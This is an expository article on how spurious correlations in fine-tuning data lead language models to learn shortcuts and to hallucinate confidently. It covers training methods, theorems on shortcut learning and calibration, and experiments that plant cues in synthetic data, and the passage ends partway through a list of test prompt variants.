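# Spurious correlations in language-model fine-tuning data and the hallucinations they can cause

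## Cues, shortcuts and hallucinations

A spurious correlation in training data statistically links a surface feature of the input to a particular answer, but the link does not hold in general. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can learn such links during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The model then follows the surface feature instead of doing the task. Several researchers hold that this is one cause of hallucination, in which a model produces fluent falsehoods with no sign of doubt. The general problem of learning the wrong feature is older than chatbots, and much of its vocabulary comes from work on image recognition.

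### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Its weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Pre-training sets the weights by training the model to predict each next token in a huge collection of text. The later stages, which developers call post-training, use much less computation. Supervised fine-tuning of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3, the model it was built on (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

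Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works from example prompts and example responses. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

so that the example response becomes more probable after that prompt. The formula treats everything in x alike. If some feature of the prompt makes the response easier to predict, using that feature lowers the loss, whether or not a person would call it relevant.

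Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and training uses its scores to adjust the language model's weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a second model to predict rankings. *WildTrace* (2026) describes DPO data as triplets of a question, a preferred response and a less preferred one. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Reinforcement learning can also work without human judges. The model writes several responses to a question, a rule checks, for example, whether the final number is right, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. In all these methods, the training signal concerns only the output and carries no information about why it was right.

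Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the same kinds of change while training far fewer parameters. It freezes each original weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their scaled product to W, giving W′ = W + γBA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a LoRA of rank 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, against 16.8 million in W. In the experiments for Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets but fell behind once a dataset exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. Those experiments compared prediction error and reward, so they don't show whether the two methods learn the same shortcuts.

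### An invented training set

Suppose a developer wants a model that checks general-knowledge claims, and fine-tunes it on these ten pairs.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is it true that the Sun orbits the Earth? | No |
| Is it true that spiders have six legs? | No |
| Is it true that Sydney is the capital of Australia? | No |
| Is it true that gold floats on water? | No |
| Is it true that penguins live at the North Pole? | No |
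| Does the Moon orbit the Earth? | Yes |
| Do ants have six legs? | Yes |
| Is Ottawa the capital of Canada? | Yes |
| Does cork float on water? | Yes |
| Do polar bears live in the Arctic? | Yes |

Every answer is correct, and the information that determines it, whether in the prompt or stored in the model, is called the task evidence. Here, that evidence is a fact about astronomy, animals or capitals. But the words "Is it true that" predict the answer just as well. They are a cue, a surface feature that does not determine the right answer. Their link with "No" is a spurious correlation, because people also use those words to ask about true claims. A model that has learned to answer "No" after those words, and "Yes" otherwise, has learned a shortcut.

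A model that relies on the shortcut wrongly answers "No" to "Is it true that Wellington is the capital of New Zealand?" and "Yes" to "Do whales lay eggs?"

The developer may never notice the shortcut. If the test questions come from the same source as the training questions, false claims will again open with "Is it true that", and the shortcut will score 100%. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the same problem with pictures in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with that layout but was reduced to guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. They define a shortcut as a rule that passes tests resembling the training data but fails on systematically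 different ones, and they point out that the network could not have learned from the training pictures that it was meant to use shape.

A language model is in a somewhat better position than that network, since pre-training has probably already taught it the capital of New Zealand. Its knowledge and the cue then favor different responses, and which one it gives depends largely on how strong each is.

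Cue strength is how often a cue and its answer go together in the training data, from chance to always. It is at its maximum in the invented set. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) vary it in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. In their synthetic biographies, a surname fixes an attribute, such as the city of birth, with probability ρ; otherwise the attribute is chosen at random from all possible values. With ten cities and ρ = 0.5, surname and city would match in 0.5 + 0.5/10, or 55%, of cases. Counterexamples, in which the cue is present but its usual answer is wrong, can lower cue strength. If the pair "Is it true that ice floats on water? Yes" were added to the invented set, "No" would follow the cue five times in six.

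Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. In their survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) define a correlation between an input feature and the target as spurious when the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. "Is it true that" would be good evidence if the developer wanted to guess whether the person asking had doubts. They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world (water birds tend to appear in front of water) from those that come from collecting the data (only the water-bird photographs carry a photographer's signature). Fine-tuning sets are prone to the second kind because developers assemble them from separate sources, each with its own purpose and phrasing.

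### Wrong labels and invented facts

So far the shortcut has produced only a wrong label, "No" instead of "Yes". If the training answers had included corrections, such as "No, the capital of Australia is Canberra", a model that followed the cue on the Wellington question would have to name another city after "No". It might write "No, the capital of New Zealand is Auckland", fabricating a falsehood that appears in neither the question nor the training data.

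A cue can lead a model to fabricate in two ways. It can favour a particular false detail, as when a surname makes the model more likely to name a certain city. It can also trigger a form of answer, such as a correction, that requires content the model does not have or that does not exist. Experiments on labels give only indirect evidence of either. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that models hallucinate less often when they select from fixed options, as in judging whether a review is positive, because such tasks leave little room for making things up. An experiment in which a cue flips "Yes" to "No" shows that the model has learned a shortcut, but a separate test is needed to find out whether the shortcut also produces invented facts.

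### What studies count as a hallucination

Broadly, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses similar wording, "plausible but false statements", and gives the example of a widely used chatbot that was asked for the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation and produced three different titles, all wrong. However, studies that report a hallucination rate have measured quite different things.

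*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers later used it for any claim that the source document does not support, even a true one. Türkoğlu cites a result of this type, in which InstructGPT added information absent from the supplied text in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Those percentages don't measure how often either model is wrong about the world. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address contradicts the passage but is right about the world.

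Other studies count wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues test released models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they count any response that disagrees with the reference answer as a hallucination. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, count only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They ask the original model each question under several different prompts, select the questions it always gets right, keep some of them out of the training data, and ask those again after fine-tuning. This isolates the damage done by fine-tuning, but it excludes every question the model could never answer, where one might expect a cue to have the most influence. For models that use software tools, researchers may also count invented tool results, as when the open model Tülu 3 wrote out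 the results of calculations it could not run.

Definitions of hallucination also differ on confidence. A model that replies "I am not sure, perhaps Auckland" has given a wrong answer, but it has also warned the reader. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would reserve the word for errors without such a warning. They audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The distinction matters here because when task evidence is weak, the model should often abstain, either by saying it does not know or by asking for the missing information. A score that groups abstentions with errors cannot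 show whether a cue has caused the model to give wrong answers where it would otherwise have abstained.

Kim and colleagues also call a confident error a "semantic illusion" if some rewording of the question, with no added hints, produces the right answer, and a "confabulation" if none does. This test suits shortcuts well. If a model has learned that Wellington is New Zealand's capital but answers wrongly when the question begins with "Is it true that", dropping those words should help. If it hasn't learned the fact, rewording can't recover it. But the test is unreliable for yes-or-no questions. In the invented set, the shortcut leads the model to answer "Yes" to "Is Wellington the capital of New Zealand?", so this rewording produces a correct answer that doesn't reflect any knowledge.

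### Sparse is not the same as ambiguous

Writers often say that shortcuts do the most harm on "sparse" tasks, but the word has two senses. Training data are sparse when they contain few relevant examples. The Tülu 3 data contain about 940,000 prompts, of which 220 teach the model who made it. A prompt is sparse when it leaves out something the answer requires. *QuestBench* (Li et al., 2025) gives the example of Janet, who had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to find how many she has now. Training on more egg problems would not supply the missing number. A prompt can also be complete even though the training data contain almost no relevant examples.

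Ambiguity is a different defect, in which a prompt fits more than one reading. The title question of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) could refer to any of several competitions, and each reading may have a good answer. Li and colleagues distinguish the two defects by the stage of problem solving at which they arise. Ambiguity arises when one turns the words into a problem, while underspecification, their term for a sparse prompt, arises when the problem is clear but a needed value is missing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, follow this distinction and measure how sparse a prompt is by the number of missing facts that are jointly needed to determine the answer. Usage varies, though, and the taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* treats ambiguity as a type of underspecification.

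All three conditions can weaken task evidence, but each needs a different response. A model with too little training data may need more examples, or it should say that it doesn't know. It should ask for the starting number in the problem about Janet's eggs, and which championship is meant in the question about the richest club.

### The claim in three links

The claim that spurious correlations cause hallucinations is common in surveys. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it in two sentences: a model may learn to associate a company's name with an outdated stock ticker, and the association then surfaces as a factual hallucination. That example concerns text from the web, hence mainly pre-training. Applied to fine-tuning, the claim is a chain:

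1. The data link: the fine-tuning data contain a correlation between a cue and an answer or behaviour.
2. The learning link: the model learns the correlation as a shortcut, so that its output changes with the cue while the task stays the same.
3. The falsehood link: where task evidence is weak, the shortcut produces confident false statements.

A misleading cue in the training data may not cause hallucinations. The model may ignore it, or learn it but change only the tone or length of its answers. Confident falsehoods also have other possible causes. Kaplan and colleagues attribute those in their experiments mainly to new facts interfering with similar old ones, which requires no misleading cue. OpenAI points to evaluations that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

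Theoretical work assumes the data link and works out whether a given kind of learner must then rely on the cue and be confident in the result. It can test the logic of the learning and falsehood links, but only for simplified models, and it cannot show that any real dataset contains the correlation. In controlled experiments, researchers create the data link by planting a cue, then vary its strength while holding the rest fixed, and measure both what the model learns and what falsehoods follow. This gives the best evidence of cause, but a planted cue may be stronger or cleaner than those in ordinary data. Observing released models shows whether the falsehoods occur in systems people use, but researchers can check the data link directly only where the developer has published the training data. For closed models, Wang and colleagues had to estimate cue strength from how often the things named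 in a question and its answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles, a figure that also rises when the two really are related. Tülu 3's training data are public, so Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, could trace odd behaviour to particular training examples and then test the learning link experimentally by training models with different numbers of those examples.

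## Why models learn shortcuts and state the results with confidence

A little arithmetic shows how the same shortcut can be harmless on most questions and produce confident errors on the rest. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question by adding two numbers:

log-odds of an answer = task evidence + cue weight

The log-odds of an answer with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so zero means even odds. If two clues err independently, the correct way to combine them is to add their log-odds. A cue that is right 90% of the time should therefore have a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. This is only an illustration, since no language model stores its evidence as two separate quantities.

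When the cue points to the wrong answer, its 2.2 is subtracted from the task evidence for the right one. If the task evidence is 6, the log-odds of the right answer are 6 − 2.2 = 3.8, and the model gives it with 98% confidence. If the task evidence is only 1, the log-odds are −1.2, and the model gives the wrong answer with 77% confidence. With no task evidence, it gives the wrong answer with 90% confidence. The table shows the probability the model gives to the wrong answer for a weaker and a stronger cue.

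| Cue right in training | Task evidence of 6 against the cue | Task evidence of 1 against the cue | No task evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4% | 36% | 60% |
| 90% | 2% | 77% | 90% |
| 99% | 20% | 97% | 99% |

Ordinary tests don't reveal this shortcut because they contain the same correlation as the training data. When the task evidence is strong, the model answers correctly even if the cue points to a different answer. When the evidence is weak, the model relies on the cue, which is still right nine times in ten, so removing the shortcut would lower test accuracy. The shortcut causes errors only when the evidence is weak and the cue is misleading.

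A sparse prompt contains little evidence about the task. An ambiguous prompt may contain plenty, but equal evidence for two readings cancels out. In both cases the cue determines the model's answer, and the model reports 90% confidence when it ought to abstain. That figure was accurate during training, when nine in ten such prompts had the answer the cue suggested. If only half of users' prompts follow the cue, the model will still report 90% confidence but be right only 50% of the time.

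### Why a perfect task feature does not remove the cue

In the invented training set about capitals and spiders, the facts determine every answer, so the cue adds no information and it is unclear why training would give it any weight. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state the point formally in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. If a task feature determines the label, then the label is independent of the cue once that feature is known, and the best predictor on the training data ignores the cue. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, add that the usual explanations assume the task feature is noisy or hard to learn, but classifiers also rely on cues when the feature is neither.

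Contrary to the objection's premise, models often lack task evidence for factual questions. When a model is fine-tuned on questions it cannot answer, using the cue lowers the training loss. Shortcuts persist even when the model has task evidence, and one cause is that training stops before they disappear.

In the simplest case, the task feature always equals the label (+1 or −1), the cue equals the label 90% of the time, and the model has one weight for each feature, both starting at zero, with no penalty on large weights. While the task weight is near zero, the loss is lowest at a cue weight of ln 9, or about 2.2. As the task weight grows, the best cue weight falls towards half that, about 1.1, where the gradient from the many examples that fit the cue cancels the gradient from the few counterexamples. The task weight grows only as the logarithm of training time, so going from 6 to 12 takes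 about 400 times as long as reaching 6. The cue's share of the total weight shrinks towards zero, as the objection predicts, but the cue weight itself does not. Given a prompt with no task evidence, the model still follows the cue with 75% confidence.

Nagarajan and colleagues trace classifiers' reliance on a spurious cue to two imbalances that the cue creates in the data, one statistical and one geometric. They study both training that stops after a finite number of steps and the classifier that unlimited training would approach. They prove that a linear classifier ignores the cue on easy tasks with neither imbalance. In an experiment, they paired images of handwritten digits with an artificial background cue and reversed the pairing at test time. Test accuracy fell steadily as they increased how often the cue matched the label in training, from chance to always.

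### Simple features come first

Another cause is that networks learn simple features sooner. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for a two-layer network trained on strings of d binary inputs. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third input, the cue, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so these counterexamples must become vanishingly rare as the strings get longer. If the network trains for as long as it would need to learn the task without the cue, then with high probability it gets nearly all the ordinary examples right and nearly all the counterexamples wrong.

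In the proof, both features grow geometrically, but the cue has a large head start because it needs only one input. Before the task feature can catch up, the cue already fits most examples, leaving little error to learn from.

If λ stays constant, the outcome can change. In a simplified version with one neuron, the log-odds that the cue produces on its own settle at ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is ln 9 again for λ = 0.1. The task feature then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ) and eventually overtakes the cue. The rate is about 0.40 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 99% of the time, so a training run of fixed length may overcome the weaker cue but not the stronger one. In the simulations, some neurons still responded to the cue even after the task feature had overtaken it, while others handled the task.

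*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) gives a more general account of this suppression. Its title term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When a model gives the right answer probability q, that example's pull on the weights is proportional to 1 − q. Before training, q is 0.5 for every example. Once the model has learned only a cue that gives the right answer in 90% of examples, the pull is 0.1 on examples that fit the cue and 0.9 on counterexamples. The average pull is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, down from 0.5, so the model still learns the task feature, but at about a third of the speed.

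Formally, one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained model's response to the second. Writing s₁ and s₂ for the strengths of the cue and the task feature, and z₂ for the response to the task feature, Pezeshki and colleagues prove that

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0 whenever s₁² > s₂²

provided that the two features are coupled, so that learning one affects the other. The proof covers two-class problems, cross-entropy loss (the loss used in fine-tuning) with a penalty on large weights, and networks so wide that their output is nearly linear in their weights.

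Counterexamples make up only a tenth of the data but contribute half of the average pull of 0.18. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) builds on this effect. Once a model has fully learned the shortcut, most of what is left to learn comes from counterexamples, and in capable models this can overcome the preference for the simple feature. Whether a shortcut survives may therefore depend on how long training continues after the model has learned it.

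### When it is cheaper to memorise the exceptions

Counterexamples can correct a shortcut only if the model has to change its rule to fit them, and a large model can memorise them instead. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious cue. They gave extra weight to rare groups, such as blond men. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the group it did worst on. Networks large enough to fit every training picture misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, even though their average accuracy was better.

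They explain this by the size of the weights. Standard training of a linear classifier tends towards the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data perfectly, and each memorised example adds to the weights' size. A model that uses the cue must memorise only the counterexamples, so its squared weight norm grows with their number, n_min. If the task feature is noisy, a model that uses it must memorise a fixed fraction of all n examples, so its squared weight norm grows with n. When n_min is much smaller than n, the model that uses the cue has smaller weights, so training tends towards it.

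The theorem that makes this precise has demanding conditions. The cue must hold in at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples and be nearly noise-free, and the task feature must have a noise variance of at least 1. There must also be at least 100 counterexamples and enough irrelevant inputs for the model to memorise them. The error on the worst group is then at least two-thirds. Without the irrelevant inputs, a classifier trained with the rare groups weighted up can keep that error below a quarter. Similarly, in simulations by Sagawa and colleagues where the cue held in 90% of examples, worst-group error rose from 28.5% in the best small model to about 55% in the largest. When the cue and label were uncorrelated, larger models did better.

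This argument needs a noisy task feature, so it does not fully answer the objection. Puli and colleagues test a perfect task feature instead. They trained a linear model on that feature, a cue that matches the label 90% of the time and is scaled ten times larger, and 298 columns of noise. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 examples, the model fitted all the training data with a loss of around 10⁻⁹, so training had not stopped too soon. When they reversed the cue, the model's accuracy was below 40%. It had used the cue for most examples and memorised the exceptions through the noise.

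The trained model provably depends more on the cue than on the perfect feature if the number of counterexamples k is below n/10, the number of inputs d is at least a constant times k log(3n), and the cue's scale exceeds a constant times √(d/k). The cue's scale matters because even a small weight on a large input has a large effect on the output. The model had only 300 weights for its 1,000 examples, so shortcuts can occur without an excess of parameters, though an excess can make them worse.

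The amount of training data also affects whether a model learns a shortcut. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest combined description of a rule and the errors it leaves. A learner should switch from a shortcut to a more complex feature only when this saves more bits on errors than the feature adds to the description of the rule. For example, correcting the errors of a cue that is right 90% of the time takes about 0.47 bits per answer. If the true rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the cue, switching to it shortens the total description after about 2,100 examples. If the cue is right 99% of the time, that takes about 12,400 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the features that neural networks learned followed the predicted order. Sparse training data can therefore favour shortcuts,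 though Kasetty and colleagues also find that limiting the data can keep a network from learning complex cues that are themselves unreliable.

These proofs concern classifiers trained from scratch. In fine-tuning, pre-training probably gives the task feature a head start for well-known facts, but it barely covers obscure ones, so for those the spurious cue may be the simplest thing left to learn.

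### A theorem about confidence

Wang and colleagues, whose synthetic biographies tie surnames to attributes, ask whether a model's confidence shows when its answer is a guess. They work with kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from the labels of the training points, using a similarity function called the kernel.

The data points lie on a sphere, divided into correlated and noisy regions. The correlated regions hold roughly a fraction ρ of the points. In one of them, 99% of the labels are +1, and in the other, 99% are −1. In the noisy region, +1 and −1 are equally likely, so a model can get the labels right only by memorising each point. The sign of the model's output f(x) is its answer, and the size, |f(x)|, is its confidence. A detector flags an answer as a hallucination if |f(x)| is below a threshold τ between 0 and 1. For this to work, the model must be confident on every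 training point and learn some but not all of the correlations.

Wang and colleagues show how kernel methods fail this test. Ridge regression, which penalises complicated functions, smooths away individual facts. With enough data, its confidence approaches 0.98 throughout the correlated regions and zero throughout the noisy region, regardless of whether a point was in the training data. At the other extreme, a kernel so narrow that each training point resembles only itself makes detection trivial. The model reproduces every training label and outputs zero everywhere else, but it learns nothing that applies to new points.

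The main theorem concerns models that both memorise and generalise, which is closer to what people want from a language model. Such a model fits every training label, noise included, and still predicts well on new points, a combination known as benign overfitting. It can arise when the number of input dimensions grows along with the data, or when the kernel is a smooth function with a very narrow spike added. The smooth part learns the correlations and the spike stores individual facts. For N training points and any δ between 0 and 1, the theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

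|f(x)| ≥ 0.98 − C/(δNᵅ) in the correlated regions,

|f(x)| ≤ C/(δNᵅ) in the noisy region,

on average over training sets, where C and α are positive constants. The error term vanishes as N grows. For any threshold below 0.98, the detector therefore passes unseen points in the correlated regions, while in the noisy region it still works.

A model that generalises well, as measured by squared error, predicts close to the average label at each point. In the correlated regions, that average has magnitude 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so a model close to it must be confident. This depends very little on kernels, since any learner whose error against the average label tends to zero must be confident on most unseen points in those regions.

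A new point in a correlated region has the expected label 99% of the time, so high confidence is justified on average, and the theorem does not show that the confident answers are mostly false. However, the detector cannot distinguish facts the model has seen from guesses that fit the pattern. These guesses are often false only if the pattern is weaker in the questions people ask than in the training data. Under a stricter definition that counts any unsupported statement as a hallucination, even the correct guesses count.

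### From kernels to language models

The neural tangent kernel links kernels to networks. Training an extremely wide network changes each weight very little. As a result, the output is almost a linear function of the changes, and the similarity between two inputs (how far training on one moves the output on the other) stays fixed. If such a network starts with near-zero output and is fully trained on squared error, it gives the same predictions as kernel regression without a penalty. Wang and colleagues note that this limit exists for transformers, the architecture of modern language models, and conclude that their theorem covers transformers. They also trained a small ordinary network on their toy data, and its confidence became a worse guide to hallucination as ρ increased.

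Real language models have finite width, so the approximation may not be accurate. It is more likely to be accurate for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from weights that already work. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) proves that fine-tuning can behave like a kernel method when a suitable prompt presents the task, and examines when and how closely it does so on 14 language tasks. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) also analyses fine-tuning as kernel regression. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) cautions that a finite network's kernel depends on its starting weights and differs from the infinite-width kernel, though it is still useful for studying training near those weights.

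Even where the approximation holds, the theorem's setting differs considerably from a chatbot's. It has one yes-or-no output instead of a sequence of tokens, squared error instead of cross-entropy, and no option to abstain. Its kernel is also fixed, so the model cannot learn new features, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar's result depends on such learning. The theorem is best read as explaining why a model's confidence can fail to warn of errors. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in language models.

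### Facts seen once, and tests that reward guessing

Models would hallucinate even if their training data contained no misleading cues. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on errors after pre-training for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. OpenAI extended it in 2025 to cover prompts and answers of "I don't know". In the extended version, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possibilities, and the training data contain no errors. Let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples. Then, with probability at least 99%,

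error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and δ (unrelated to the δ in the kernel theorem) measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the data. For birthdays, E is 364. If 20% of 100 million training examples are such singletons and the model is perfectly calibrated, its error rate is at least 18%.

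The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next one will be new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts appear only once in the training data, then many others never appear, and a calibrated model that reproduces the style of its data will supply answers for those too. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes between two consequences of the 2023 bounds, that hallucinations must exist and that their rate roughly equals the probability that the next fact will be new.

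The result depends on calibration. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a poor model of its training text, and pre-training tends to make δ small. Later stages of training may not, and OpenAI gives the example of GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore applies to models after pre-training, and fine-tuning can bring the error rate below it. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for pre-training to cause errors on facts that appear more than once in the training data, or on systematic matters such as arithmetic.

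The bound covers errors that come from scarce data, and it doesn't account for cues because it assumes that answers are random and no feature of a question can predict them. Guesses made without a cue also tend to vary. When OpenAI's researchers asked an open model for one author's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, so repeating the question would have exposed the guess. A strong cue produces the same wrong answer every time. Following a cue that predicts the right answer 90% of the time beats picking at random, so a strong cue can reduce the number of errors on questions that resemble the training data while making the model more confident in the errors that remain.

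OpenAI argues that models don't learn to abstain in later training because the tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and any other response earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so abstaining is never the best choice. OpenAI's researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine were graded this way. They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, or nine points when t is 90%, so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

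This argument also concerns guessing in general, but it applies to cues because rewarding models for answering removes the abstentions that might have stopped a shortcut from producing a falsehood. The proposed scoring would not fully restore those abstentions. With a confidence target of 75%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, so a model that is 90% confident in a cue-driven answer expects to gain 0.6 points by answering. If the cue is right only half the time, the model loses an average of one point per question.

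## Experiments that plant a misleading cue

If the theory is right, a stronger cue should make a model answer more often when it ought to abstain, and its answers should follow the cue. Several research groups have tested this by planting cues in training data.

### Surnames and invented people

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test, using synthetic biographies. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded descriptions of each. They then fine-tuned the models on 30 question-and-answer pairs for each of 5,000 of those 10,000 people. The surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, which they varied from 0 to 0.9.

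To teach the model to abstain, they added questions about people who appeared nowhere else in the training data, with the answer "I don't know". These questions made up 12% of the fine-tuning data. The unknown people's names followed the same distribution as the known people's names, so a surname could not indicate that a person was unknown. The model's only sound reason to abstain was that it had no memory of the full name.

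The tests covered 5,000 known people, who appeared in the models' training text but not in their training questions, and 5,000 unknown people. As ρ rose, the models gave fewer correct answers about known people and answered "I don't know" less often about unknown people. Both effects appeared at every size from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and larger models were no less affected.

Any answer about a person who does not exist is a fabrication, so the decline in abstention is direct evidence that a cue can cause hallucinations. Wang and colleagues examined the decline in recall more closely in a mid-sized model. It almost never gave false answers about people it had read about, and nearly all of its lost accuracy came from saying "I don't know". The stronger cue had therefore made the model abstain more often about known people and less often about unknown ones. Weaker memories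 would explain both errors. If the surname usually gives the answer, learning the full name improves the model's predictions less, and the model becomes worse at telling known people from unknown ones.

The surname also influenced the models' hallucinations. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked the models for the birthplaces of people absent from the training data and counted how often the answer was the city tied to the surname. As ρ increased, the models gave that city more often, and most hallucination detectors became less accurate. The same thing happened with SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter open model that was pretrained on ordinary text before it was trained on the biographies.

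In these experiments, the biographies already contained the correlation before any fine-tuning on questions. A variant introduced the cue only during fine-tuning by linking a question's wording to its subject, so that questions about a person's profession, for example, usually came in one fixed form. When training the models to abstain, Wang and colleagues applied this link only to questions about unknown people and varied the wording evenly for known ones. The fixed form therefore became a sign that the answer was "I don't know". As the link grew stronger, the models again recalled less about known people and more often invented answers about unknown ones instead of abstaining, even though a question's wording is unrelated to whether the person exists.

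Even with no planted correlation, teaching a model to say "I don't know" about one attribute hardly changed how often it said it about the others.

### A common fact displaces a rare one

The surname led models to invent facts about strangers, but a cue can also produce false statements about things the training data did cover. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases in which a model neglects one condition in a question because another dominates. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea named the politician Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" outweighed "singer".

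Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured the effect with two sets of statements that share most of their text. In the common set, the shared text appears with some distinctive words a and leads to answer A. In the rare set, it appears with other words b and leads to answer B. The model makes an overshadowing error when it sees b and answers A. The relative hallucination rate is

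R = p(A | shared text with b) / p(A | shared text with a)

The denominator corrects for how well the model has learned the common set. If the model gives answer A 90% of the time when A is right and 45% of the time when B is right, R is 0.45/0.90, or 0.5.

To control the data completely, they built the statements from randomly chosen tokens and trained models on them from scratch. They varied the ratio P of common to rare statements from 2:1 to 100:1 and found that

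R = α log(P/P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of the imbalance therefore adds the same amount to the hallucination rate, whether from 2:1 to 4:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1.

This result fits the additive model of cue and task evidence well. The shared text is a cue for answer A, which it predicts with a probability of 67% at 2:1, 91% at 10:1 and 99% at 100:1. The log-odds of A given only the shared text are ln P, which is the weight an ideal learner would give that cue. Under the formula, the rate of false answers therefore rises linearly with the cue weight. This can hold only over a limited range, because the rate cannot grow forever.

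The hallucination rate also rose with the logarithm of the ratio between the length of the whole prompt and the length of its distinctive part, so a model can easily miss a single decisive word in a long, familiar question. Zhang and colleagues varied this ratio from 1:1 to 100:1. When "singer" is the one distinctive token in a seven-token prompt, the ratio is 7.

They then tested fine-tuning on models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters, using invented facts so that knowledge from pre-training would not interfere. The tasks included places, times, gender, negation and simple logic. In one task, the answer was "New York City" for many event descriptions and "Barcelona" for a few, all with the same question about where the event took place. The logarithmic relationship also held here. The prompts were complete, because the description identified the event, but the training data for the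 rarer answer was sparse. Every training statement was true within the invented world, so checking the data for errors would not have prevented the false answers.

### Sentence patterns

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether grammar can act as a cue. They took pairs of names and facts derived from Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. They gave each of 17 such relations its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. For instance, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They kept the wording vague for every relation so that no single word revealed the subject.

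They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 such sentences. Cue strength was 100% throughout, since each relation always came with its own pattern. The test asked the models to complete a sentence about a given name, first in the pattern that belonged to the relation and then in one borrowed from a relation in another subject area. It used five variants of each prompt:

- Exact prompts repeated the training wording.
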